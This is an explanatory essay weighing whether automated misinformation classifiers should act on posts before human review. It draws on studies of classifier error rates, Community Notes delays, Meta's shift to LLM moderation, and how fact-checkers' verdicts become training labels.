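# Can automated misinformation classifiers act as a first line of defence without human review?

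## What misinformation classifiers do and how their errors are counted

A misinformation classifier is software that assigns online content to a category such as "false" or "not false", usually with a score. Misinformation is false or misleading content presented as fact, whether or not the person posting it means to deceive. According to Kayyali's *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (2025), large-scale use of classifiers in content moderation began around 2017, when Google announced that it would train them to find terrorist and extremist material. Platforms then extended them to other kinds of content.

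People post billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, and a few thousand reviewers cannot look at them all. So some people argue that software should act on false content before anyone has seen it. Others think only a person should decide whether to act.

Most published figures on automated moderation cover all rule-breaking content, including nudity, scams and counterfeit goods. Misinformation is a small part of that content. It is harder to classify than nudity, which is visible in the picture, because whether a claim is false depends on facts that are usually not in the post.

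### One post's path through a platform

Suppose a user posts a picture with the words "Drinking baking soda cures cancer". *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about this claim in a test set drawn from misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media.

The platform's software extracts the words from the picture and compares the post with content the platform has already dealt with. If nothing matches, a model calculates a score, say 0.87 out of 1, for how likely the post is to be misinformation. The score has no effect by itself. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that makes the prediction and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human review team. Some platforms also attach a label or a warning screen.

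The system acts on a post when its score exceeds a set threshold. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers with two thresholds, where posts with moderate scores go to a reviewer and only those with very high scores are removed automatically. If our platform removes posts above 0.95 and sends those above 0.70 to a person, the baking soda post goes to a reviewer. If the company lowers the removal threshold to 0.85, the system removes the same post before anyone has looked at it, even though the model has not changed. Companies do change their thresholds. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that its filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down.

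TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation* describes a slower route for claims that are new or still developing, which go to outside fact-checkers. The company may keep the video out of the For You feed, its main stream of recommendations, while they work. If the fact-checkers confirm harmful misinformation, moderators remove the video or restrict its reach. If the fact-checkers cannot verify the claim either way, TikTok may label the video "unverified" and keep it out of the feed.

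### Matching, choosing and judging

"Detecting misinformation" can mean at least three different jobs, which correspond to steps in the work of human fact-checkers. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) lists those steps in order: decide whether a claim deserves checking, look for an earlier check of the same claim, gather evidence, and reach a verdict.

Claim matching means finding further copies of a claim that a person has already checked. For exact and near-exact copies of images and videos, platforms use hashing, which turns a file into a short string of characters that software can compare with others. Reworded claims are harder to match. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on about 206,000 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. In one example, the software should connect a rambling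 German post about elections and an "occupier statute" to the checked claim "Germany is an occupied country", which appears nowhere in the post. A system succeeded if it put a relevant claim among its top ten suggestions. That is a sensible target for a tool that helps a fact-checker search, but much too loose for one that removes posts by itself.

Matching can also go wrong in the other direction. Meta describes three nearly identical images about public health. The first is misleading, the second is a screenshot of it, and in the third, two small wording changes make the headline accurate. Software will miss the screenshot if it requires too close a match, and will remove the accurate version if it allows too much difference.

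Fact-checking systems choose what to check by check-worthiness, meaning how much a claim deserves checking given its likely reach and harm. This step produces a queue of claims for people or more resource-intensive software to check, without judging whether the claims are true. Systems usually begin by filtering out statements that nobody could verify or that aren't worth the effort, mainly because searching for evidence and weighing it takes a lot of resources at scale, as *ContextClaim* (2026) points out.

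The third job is to judge a new claim false when no person has yet done so. A classifier doing this job acts as a "first line of defence without human review" if the platform then removes, demotes or labels the post based on that judgement. Platforms also act automatically on matched copies before anyone has seen the particular post, but in those cases the software applies a verdict that a person reached. The dispute is mostly about claims that no person has judged.

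### What the software examines

In *SoK*, a survey of the research, Xiao and Mayer (2025) distinguish five things that misinformation classifiers assess: single claims, news articles, user accounts, networks of accounts, and whole websites.

The signals a classifier uses depend on what it is classifying. For an article, it might use wording, such as emotional language or a clickbait headline. For an account, it might use the account's age, profile and posting habits, and for a network, how accounts share each other's posts. Website classifiers use things like the domain name and hosting arrangements as well as the text. For a claim, a classifier can compare the statement with evidence from elsewhere.

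Only that comparison bears directly on whether something is true. The other signals are features that tend to accompany falsehood. An angry tone may be more common in false articles, but plenty of accurate articles are angry, and a careful liar can write calmly. A website's poor reputation is evidence about its output as a whole, but rather weak evidence about a particular article. Patterns of spread are also less useful for a first line of defence, because a post has to spread before there is any pattern to measure.

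### Trained classifiers and LLMs that look things up

The older way to build a classifier is to collect posts or claims that people have labelled true or false and train a model to reproduce the labels. Researchers also score the model against these labels, which are called the ground truth. Running the model on a new post takes little computation. But the model learns whatever distinguishes the examples labelled true from those labelled false, and that may have little to do with the facts.

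Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found that a trained model correctly labelled about 62% of a set of climate claims from social media when it received only the text of each claim and no evidence. It beat language models that were given retrieved evidence. The researchers suspect that the wording of the claims in that collection gave away the labels, which would not help the model label claims from anywhere else.

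A large language model (LLM) is a general text model that can be used to check claims in several ways. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, describe LLMs that are only instructed to judge a claim, LLMs trained further on labelled examples, and LLMs connected to a source of evidence. A system with a source of evidence isolates the claim ("drinking baking soda cures cancer"), turns it into a search query and retrieves documents. The model then compares the documents with the claim and returns a verdict of supported, refuted, or not enough information. More elaborate versions search again if the first results are inconclusive.

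Classifiers are much more accurate when they have evidence to check claims against. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that a small language model reached 52.0% accuracy without evidence, while a system using that model with live web search reached 76.4%. The main difficulty is finding the right evidence. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the evidence their systems had retrieved with evidence chosen by human annotators, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points.

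A model's accuracy also depends on the evidence it is given. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 LLMs, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, on thousands of claims already rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with PolitiFact's six-point ratings, standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 without outside sources. Web search improved results moderately. The best model reached 0.90 when it was given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Those summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, and the database covered the claims being tested, so the 0.90 shows how well a model can find and apply an existing human verdict, which is closer to claim matching than to judging a new claim.

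A classifier that looks up answers can take recent events into account. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, for example when a regulator acts or a company alters a policy. Labels from last year may be wrong today, so a label is well defined only if it comes with a date. Niwa and colleagues therefore give the model a reference time for each claim.

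### Counting errors

A classifier can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is acceptable content that it marks as misinformation, and a false negative is misinformation that it lets through. Take 100 invented posts, of which 10 are misinformation:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 8 | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Acceptable content | 4 (false positives) | 86 | 90 |
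| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of the screened content that is misinformation, here 10%. Recall is the share of all misinformation that gets flagged: 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are misinformation: 8 out of 12, or about 67%. Researchers often combine the two in a single figure, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it comes to about 0.73. (The scale in DeVerna and colleagues' study is an F1 averaged over the six ratings.)

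Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct. In the table it is 94%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 90%. Kayyali warns that a platform could call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of these measures. "Error rate" is ambiguous too. The classifier in the table wrongly flags 4 of the 90 acceptable posts, or about 4%, but a third of the posts it flags are acceptable. Someone whose post has been removed will probably care more about the second figure, which also rises as misinformation becomes rarer, even if the classifier treats each kind of post the same way.

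Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a stricter setting flags only five posts, all of them misinformation. Precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 50%. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so no formula can determine it.

Any mistakes in the ground-truth labels also affect all these counts, because a "false positive" is strictly a disagreement with those labels. Niwa and colleagues, for example, had three professional annotators label each claim, at about $7.50 a claim, and settled conflicts between "supported" and "refuted" by majority vote.

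### How much people are involved

People are involved in every system because they write the rules, supply the labels and set the thresholds. Human review means, more narrowly, that a person judges an individual case, either before action is taken or afterwards on appeal.

At one end, the software's decision stands and no person ever reviews the case. With appeal only, the software still acts first, but a user who objects can have a person reconsider, provided the appeal reaches one. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Four months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users could often contest a wrongful ban only through more AI. Both sources cover rule-breaking in general rather than misinformation specifically.

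In a sampled audit, people check a selection of the system's decisions to see how well it is performing. An audit can lead a company to fix a bad threshold, but it does not restore wrongly removed posts outside the sample. The sample also has to include posts that the software let through, because flagged posts alone can be used to estimate precision but not recall.

Review before action is the most demanding arrangement, since the platform leaves a post untouched until a person has decided what to do. Real systems don't always fit this definition neatly. If TikTok withholds a video from its main feed while fact-checkers assess it, the review comes before the final decision but after the first restriction.

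The EU's public database of moderation decisions records automated detection separately from automated decision, and the European Commission's *API and Schema* allows a decision to be marked as "partially" automated. In the six months to September 2026, platforms submitted about 3.8 billion decisions, of which the Commission counted 43% as fully automated. The decisions cover all kinds of content, including online marketplace listings, so the 43% figure does not show how often software alone decides that a claim is false.

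### Three positions

The first position is that classifiers should act on probable misinformation immediately, because people can check only a small fraction of posts. The second is that a person must judge a claim false before a platform acts against it. The third is that classifiers should only help people check accounts whose posts reach or sway many others, such as those of institutions, celebrities and politicians.

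Five questions divide them:

- How accurate are classifiers in use, on claims and topics they were not built on?
- What does a given error rate amount to across millions of posts?
- How does the cost of suppressing a true statement compare with the cost of leaving a false one up?
- Does human review actually correct the software's mistakes?
- Who sets the rules, and who answers when a decision is wrong?

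## The case for letting classifiers act first

The main argument for acting before human review is about time. In its strongest form it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People post far more than other people can read and check.
2. A false post does most of its harm soon after it appears.
3. A correction that comes later reaches few of the people whom the post misled.
4. Therefore something has to act before a person can, and only software is fast enough.

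Someone can accept this argument without believing that classifiers judge better than people, as long as they believe that a quick, imperfect judgement prevents more harm than a careful one that comes a day late or never.

### More posts than people can watch

Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025), in *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, worked out how TikTok numbers its posts and used the pattern to find almost every post from one hour in April 2024. Users had created about 12 million posts in that hour, and the researchers estimated a total of 269 million for the day. The videos averaged about 21 seconds, so it would take roughly 190,000 people, each watching for eight hours without a break, to see one day's posts once, without looking anything up.

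Platforms such as TikTok have moderators but send new claims to outside fact-checkers, and there are few of them. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *2026 census*). Ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. If the 437 projects divided TikTok's daily posts equally, each would get about 600,000 a day.

Most of these projects are small. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations and found that 62% had ten or fewer full-time employees, 38% had cut staff during the year, and three-quarters had budgets under $500,000. They also covered fewer subjects than the year before. For example, the share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75% to 56%.

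Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the share of false posts that get checked, partly because nobody knows how many false posts there are. The nearest evidence comes from Community Notes, the system on X in which users write corrections that appear once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found that only 11.5% of 1.8 million notes reached the agreement needed for publication. A review, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), cites a finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed one. The share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

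Some of those notes were rightly left unpublished. About 68% of the posts in Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' data had a note arguing that no correction was needed, so a low publication rate doesn't mean that the system missed nine in ten false posts. But these figures cover only posts that someone wrote a note on, so they leave out false posts that nobody noticed.

### The first hours

Most of the evidence on delay also comes from Community Notes, because X publishes the data. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research by Renault and others in which notes took 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its total audience. In another study they cite, only 13.5% of helpful notes had appeared by the post's half-life, roughly the point at which it has had half its total spread. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found an average delay of 65.7 hours, though a minority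 of very late notes can raise an average like that.

The delay comes from waiting for somebody to write a note and then for enough people to rate it. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before the first note and another 7.2 hours before the raters reached a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026) found medians of 6.1 to 7.1 hours and 6.4 to 7.3 hours for the same two steps, across health posts in different media formats. Even if software wrote a perfect note instantly, the wait for ratings would still take most of a working day.

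In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its LLM, Grok, drafts a note and human contributors rate it and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions of these notes written up to early May, on 10,600 posts. The contributors' suggestions generally made the notes more helpful. But the notes were published less often than notes written by people alone or by AI alone, and they took longer to reach a verdict. The main bottleneck was a shortage of raters, since X doesn't calculate a note's score until it has five ratings. The comparison is a little unfair to Collaborative Notes, because they mostly covered posts that had attracted no other notes and may have interested fewer raters. Still, it supports the case for letting software act first, because a system that waits for several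 volunteers will be slow however fast the drafting is.

Mohammadi and colleagues report that in X's own experiments, users who saw a corrective note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share it. An automatic label in the first few minutes could reach most of the audience that a note now misses. But users tend to trust a note that explains the context more than a bare flag that marks a post as false, so the label would probably need to include reasons and sources to be as persuasive.

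The premise about early harm is the weakest. These studies measure audiences and reposts, but harm doesn't always follow the same timetable. A false post about where to vote does its damage by the time the polls close, while a false cancer cure can harm a sick person who searches for it a year later. Timing also differs between platforms. Steel and colleagues found that the most common gap between a TikTok post and a comment on it was just under a day, which suggests that people are still discovering many TikTok posts when a correction on X would be too late. Comments are only a rough guide to viewing, but it would be a mistake to apply X's timings to every platform.

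People also react faster than the timing of published notes suggests. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), over 99% of the misleading posts had a comment disputing them before anyone had created a note. By the time a first note typically appeared, posts whose notes were later displayed had an average of 70 such comments, while posts that never had a note or a request for one had about 9. These comments don't slow a post's spread, and many viewers never open the replies, but a platform could treat a sudden surge of them as a warning. The number of comments would matter more than whether there were any, since ordinary posts had some too.

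### Consistency, cost and moderators' health

Besides speed, supporters of automation cite consistency. Two tired reviewers may treat the same post differently, whereas a company can apply one model and one threshold to everything. In its March 2026 announcement of new enforcement systems, Meta (2026) said that AI helps it apply human judgement "more consistently across billions of pieces of content". It also said that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Consistency helps only if the judgement is right. If a model misclassifies a piece of slang, the error recurs wherever the slang appears, affecting more posts than one reviewer's misunderstanding would. But a company can correct a fault in one model more easily than it can change the habits of thousands of reviewers.

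Human review is also expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid their annotators about $7.50 a claim. At that rate, checking one claim in each of TikTok's daily posts would cost around $2 billion a day. No platform would do this, and most posts contain nothing to check, but the figure helps explain why companies want a cheaper first step.

The third reason is that automation could spare human moderators distressing work. Meta wants AI to take over "repetitive reviews of graphic content". APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* criticises the company's plans, but it also describes the old system of human review as dependent on underpaid workers and "outsourced trauma". This is a strong reason to automate decisions about violent or sexual images but a weaker one for misinformation, because a false claim about vaccines or taxes is rarely distressing to look at unless it comes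 with something like mislabelled war footage.

### Meta's move to LLM reviewers

Meta is running the largest live experiment in replacing human reviewers with software. The experiment covers enforcement of the company's rules in general, so it is indirect evidence about misinformation.

In a 2025 statement quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Meta said it was starting to see LLMs perform better than people "for select policy areas". TechRound reported that Meta was already using LLMs to take posts out of the queue for human review when the model was confident enough that they were harmless. In March 2026, the company announced that it would introduce more advanced systems over the next few years and rely less on outside firms. Those firms include Accenture, which has supplied human moderators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators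 in Favor of AI* (2026).

The change went faster than that timetable suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had replaced about half of all human review requests. Meta wanted them to handle at least 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to summaries of the story in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* and The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, describes the 90% as a target for all content review, including advertisements.

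These percentages are shares of the cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, not of all posts, most of which no reviewer ever saw. Under an arrangement like Meta's, a post that scores too low for automatic removal, like the baking soda post, could go to an LLM instead of a reviewer, making software the second line of defence as well as the first.

Meta's evidence consists of its own test results. In March Meta said that the new systems had:

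- found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught
- helped to cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%
- caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

None of its examples is about misinformation. A suspicious web address and unusually low prices may reveal a fake shop, and in solicitation the message itself is the offence, but a false claim about a vaccine may have no such signs.

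By June, Meta was claiming more generally that its LLMs make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. The figures are averages from internal tests run since March, according to The Decoder. In its fullest statement of the claim, given to the Guardian and reproduced in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), Meta said the systems make 13% fewer mistakes "when enforcing against violating content".

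Meta's statements leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge this. Both figures are relative, and the company hasn't said how often its reviewers are wrong. A system that makes 13% fewer mistakes would get 87 decisions in 1,000 wrong if reviewers get 100 wrong, but 261 if reviewers get 300 wrong. Meta also hasn't said which rules and languages the tests covered, or whether "mistakes" means only wrongful removals.

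It is also unclear who decided what the right answers were. According to heise, Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If the company used similar decisions to grade the test, a high score would mainly show that a model agrees with the people it learned from. The comparison is also with Meta's ordinary reviewers, who work quickly through a queue and would be easier to outperform than a fact-checker who spends an afternoon on a single claim.

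In the United States, Meta has moved towards more human involvement in handling misinformation, though of a different kind. In early 2025 it announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme there with Community Notes, which depends on human raters. Meta has gone further than any other company in automating review, but it does not rely on its LLMs to settle American disputes about truth.

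Some of Meta's employees doubt that the new systems work as well as the company says. In June, employees told the Financial Times that Meta was introducing the systems too quickly, that the models removed or hid harmless posts, and that the company lacked adequate measures of their performance. Meta rejected the criticism. In November, employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". They described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost about half their staff, and said the software handled nuance poorly, particularly outside English. According to Dupré's account of the story, they also said users now found it harder to get a bad decision reversed.

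The same Guardian story, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), cited Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. It can count only the cases it hears about, so part of the rise may come from more people reporting them. Meta replied that claims of political bias in its enforcement were baseless, repeated its 13% and 10% figures, and said that users could appeal.

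Both sides have something at stake. The employees have watched colleagues lose their jobs, and the Financial Times reported that the shift could save Meta billions of dollars a year, although the company says its reason is quality. Both accounts can be true. A system can make fewer mistakes on average because it does well on English scams and spam, yet do worse than a person on Tamil satire. Judging misinformation is more like judging satire, since the reviewer has to know the context, so the employees' complaints are probably a better guide than Meta's averages to how well the system handles misinformation.

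### Does the conclusion follow?

The case for some automation is hard to dispute. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government expert body, brought together platforms, fact-checkers and academics to discuss the question. CDEI's *The role of AI in addressing misinformation on social media platforms* concluded that dealing with harmful misinformation on this scale would be "impossible by purely human means". But CDEI used the phrase "first line of defence" only for filters that block material somebody has already judged and banned. The figures on volume support such filters as much as they support software that judges new claims.

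Reviewers may not need to check everything. The most common number of views for a TikTok post in Steel and colleagues' data was around 100, while the average was about 2,500, so a fairly small share of posts must account for most of the views. More than half had no comments. Most posts also have nothing to do with misinformation. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) estimated that conspiracy theories made up about 0.1% of the longer videos posted in the United States, or around a thousand videos a month in 2023. That is a lower bound for one kind of misinformation in one country, but a small team could watch a thousand videos in a month.

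There are so many posts that only software can find the ones human reviewers should check for misinformation. That volume is a reason to use software to select posts for review, but it doesn't on its own justify letting software act on them.

The rest of the case depends on speed, where the evidence is less decisive than it looks. The delays on X are those of unpaid volunteers who have to agree across political lines. Professional fact-checks usually take even longer, as De and colleagues point out, but a fact-checker has to research and write an article. A paid reviewer with a short queue of fast-spreading posts, who only had to decide whether to hold each one back for now, might take minutes. Platforms have some control over how long review takes. CDEI mentions a proposal from New York University to double the number of moderators, whereas Meta is cutting its own. The average share of fact-checkers'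 revenue that came from Meta's programme also fell, from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, according to the International Fact-Checking Network. Doubling the number of moderators could shorten the wait for the posts that matter most, though people still couldn't read everything.

An automated system can also act early without deciding what is true. CDEI lists "friction" among the measures platforms use, meaning small obstacles that make people think before they share. A platform could add friction to any post that is spreading unusually fast, whatever its content, until a reviewer has looked at it. This would also slow down accurate news, which is a real drawback, but it wouldn't label any true statement false.

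The need to act quickly doesn't make a classifier more accurate. The platforms at CDEI's forum acknowledged that relying more on automation in 2020 had led them to wrongly mark substantially more content as misinformation. Acting fast makes this problem worse for new claims, where quick action would be most valuable, because the software has the least evidence to use. In the first hour after an explosion or a surprise announcement, there may be no reliable report for a model to retrieve, so it has to rely on the claim's wording and the account's reputation.

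There is plenty of evidence about old claims that keep coming back, such as those about baking soda and cancer, but people have usually judged these claims already, and matching can deal with many of the copies. The case for letting a classifier act on its own prediction is strongest when good evidence is already public but no fact-checker has checked the particular claim.

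## The case that people must judge what is false

Even when good evidence is public, someone or something has to decide whether it shows that a particular post is false. People who want a person to decide argue that falsity isn't a property of a post's text, because the words alone may not show whether the writer is presenting a claim as fact. "Drinking baking soda cures cancer" is misinformation when offered as advice, but a doctor may quote it to warn patients, and a comedian may use it as a joke.

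The right verdict also depends on when a claim is checked. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes a claim that the rapper DMX took a Covid-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. The fact-checking website Snopes rated it "unproven" on 9 April 2021. Three days later, after more evidence had come out, PolitiFact rated the same claim "false".

A trained classifier has no direct access to any of this. It extends choices that people made at a particular time, under particular rules, to posts they never saw.

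### How one team turned verdicts into labels

*Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of those choices. Two social scientists met for about eight months with two data scientists at the University of Bristol who were building a misinformation classifier. Together they noted the points where a different reasonable decision would have produced a different system. All four wrote the study, so the data scientists were partly criticising their own work.

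Nielsen and McConville (2022) describe their dataset in *MuMiN*. The dataset contains about 13,000 claims checked by 115 fact-checking organisations, linked to more than 20 million posts on Twitter, now X.

The team first decided which signals to use. They assumed that people who discuss misinformation differ from other users in their followers and posting habits, that they use different images and hashtags, and that false claims spread faster. Earlier research partly supported each assumption. But a model that relies on these signals may flag an accurate post because of who shared it.

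Nielsen and McConville next chose where to get the claims. They searched Google's database of fact-checks for "coronavirus" and "covid" in dozens of languages to find active organisations, then collected every claim those organisations had checked. About half the claims in the finished dataset are about Covid-19. Fact-checkers mostly choose claims they already doubt, so about 95% of the claims are labelled "misinformation".

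This imbalance gives a model few examples of true claims, especially surprising ones, and makes it more likely to flag them. The team decided against adding articles from trusted news outlets because a model might then learn to tell the two collections apart instead of telling true claims from false ones. Either way, the dataset would differ greatly from an ordinary day's posts, most of which are acceptable.

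The team then had to fit the fact-checkers' many verdicts into two labels:

| Fact-checker's verdict | What the team did with the claim |
|---|---|
| "True", "correct", "mostly true" | Labelled it factual |
| "Half true", "misleading", "mostly false", "false", "pants on fire" | Labelled it misinformation |
| "Questionable", "more complex than that", "satire" | Left it out |

Nielsen and McConville labelled "half true" statements as misinformation because they thought a statement with a significant false part was misleading. That is defensible, but it trains a model to flag statements that are partly accurate. If they had labelled half-truths as factual, the same model would have learned to let them through. They mention an earlier team that left out partly true claims, so a model trained on that team's data would have had no half-truths to learn from.

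A stricter threshold wouldn't necessarily protect half-truths. The score reflects the model's confidence in the label, and a half-truth gets the same label as a complete fabrication, so both could score 0.97.

Leaving inconclusive verdicts out of the training labels gives the model only two categories, whereas a fact-checker can also say that nobody knows yet. A score of 0.5 means that a post resembles both kinds of example, not that the evidence is unsettled. An unsettled rumour could easily score 0.9 if it resembles earlier false ones. The model also has no category for satire, so it has to classify a joke as either factual or misinformation.

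Nielsen and McConville labelled 2,500 verdicts by hand and trained a model to label the rest. The model rarely confused "factual" verdicts with "misinformation" ones, so it also applied their rule about half-truths consistently throughout the dataset.

Linking claims to posts and articles was more error-prone. The team used software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. In one of their examples, it linked a news article reporting Aung San Suu Kyi's detention during Myanmar's 2021 coup to a claim that a photo showed her being detained. The article could be accurate even if the photo was mislabelled. A post that repeated a false claim to rebut it could also get the same label as one that spread it, because the classifier's task was to identify posts *discussing* the claim. Nielsen and McConville acknowledge that the linking produced some wrong labels and offer smaller versions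 of the dataset with stricter matching.

A test might not reveal these choices, because it uses the same labels. If the model flags a half-truth that the team labelled misinformation, that counts as a success.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues conclude that no misinformation classifier can be neutral. They recommend that developers document their choices, report how uncertain a model is, and keep re-evaluating it as facts and rules change. But they accept that automated detection can help with the scale of the problem, and they don't say that a person must review every case. They studied only one project in depth, but anyone who trains a classifier on fact-checkers' verdicts would face most of the same choices.

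### The laboratory-leak claim

Labels can also go out of date. According to Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, for most of 2020 Western media widely dismissed the claim that Covid-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, as a conspiracy theory. The Associated Press (2021) reported that in February 2021 Facebook expanded its list of false claims it would remove to include the claim that the virus was created in a Chinese laboratory.

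Facebook reversed this policy on 26 May 2021. In a note added to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), the company said it would no longer remove claims that the virus was "man-made or manufactured", citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin and advice from health experts. PolitiFact withdrew an earlier verdict from its database and described the claim as "widely disputed".

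The verdict had changed from "false" to "unsettled". Under Nielsen and McConville's rules, the claim would lose its misinformation label and be left out of the dataset. A team could correct the dataset by deleting one entry, but a model trained on the old version would keep whatever it had learned until somebody retrained it.

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues report that platforms use fact-checkers' verdicts to train their models, and warn that an algorithm could reproduce an outdated verdict. They don't identify a classifier that learned this particular verdict, but they describe a related mistake during the controversy. Facebook automatically labelled a news article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation, then corrected the label after the outlet complained.

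The wording of the claim caused trouble too. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) described the old policy as a ban on suggesting that the virus "emerged from a laboratory". But a natural virus can also escape from a laboratory where people are studying it. If journalists treated the two claims as one, software that groups posts by similar meaning could easily do the same.

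However, the example is awkward for supporters of human judgement because people made the original decisions. Facebook's staff wrote the policy and PolitiFact's journalists reached the verdict. Requiring a person to judge each claim first would not have prevented either decision. It might have helped with the article about the World Health Organization, since a reviewer could have noticed that the article criticised an institution and checked whether it made the banned claim.

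### How often fact-checkers agree

It would matter less whose labels a classifier learned from if professional fact-checkers nearly always agreed. They come close to doing so on plain falsehoods.

*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker rated Donald Trump's statements during his first presidency. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact called true or mostly true, the Post had listed only one as false or misleading. This is slightly weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the Post's database contained no true statements, so the Post may have accepted a missing statement or never checked it.

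The two organisations agreed much less about how false a statement was. Their severity ratings had a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. They almost always agreed on PolitiFact's worst category, "pants on fire", but the Post's ratings of PolitiFact's half-truths looked almost random. For example, Trump said that he had won awards for environmental protection. The Post gave this its worst standard rating, while PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) found the same pattern in an earlier set of political statements. Fact-checkers agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in between.

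Lee and colleagues looked beyond politicians' statements and found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact appeared to have checked. The ratings were identical for about 70%. The researchers examined the other 228 by hand and found only one real contradiction. In 98 cases Snopes had used a category that PolitiFact lacks, such as "miscaptioned", and in 57 the two sites had checked different claims. Differences in emphasis explained another 59, and differences in timing explained 13, as with DMX.

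That is reassuring about fact-checkers' honesty and competence, but less reassuring for someone building a dataset, because a difference with a good explanation can still produce different labels. When Lee and colleagues simply merged "mostly true" with "true" and "mostly false" with "false", about a quarter of the verdicts still differed. The two organisations also aren't fully independent, since PolitiFact's article on DMX cited Snopes's.

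Agreement was lower on the kind of material that a platform's software flags. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked three professional fact-checkers to research 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected for checking, and to rate each one true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three chose the same rating for 49% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42%, and all three differed on 9%. They agreed less about political articles than about others.

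The difference in samples probably explains much of the gap between this result and Lee and colleagues'. Two organisations are most likely to publish verdicts on the same claim when it is prominent and specific. Facebook's software had picked out whole articles, which can mix accurate statements with misleading ones.

In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had experts with fact-checking experience judge claims taken from chatbots' answers about the news. Agreement was 0.39, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. According to the paper, most of the differences were about how strictly to apply the standard rather than about the facts. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Experts could agree on which governments had said so and still disagree about whether that was enough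 to support "most".

Wilde and colleagues told their experts to mark ambiguous claims as true and to reserve "false" for clear contradictions. Nielsen and McConville had labelled half-truths as misinformation. Both rules are reasonable, but classifiers trained on the two sets of labels could classify the same statement in opposite ways.

### What researchers built these systems to do

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues worry that a company may treat a high accuracy score as a reason to do without moderators. Few of the researchers who publish such scores have proposed this. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) examined 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking and recorded the stated purpose of each system. Only 4% of the papers proposed automated content moderation, a category that includes software that complements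 human moderators as well as software that replaces them.

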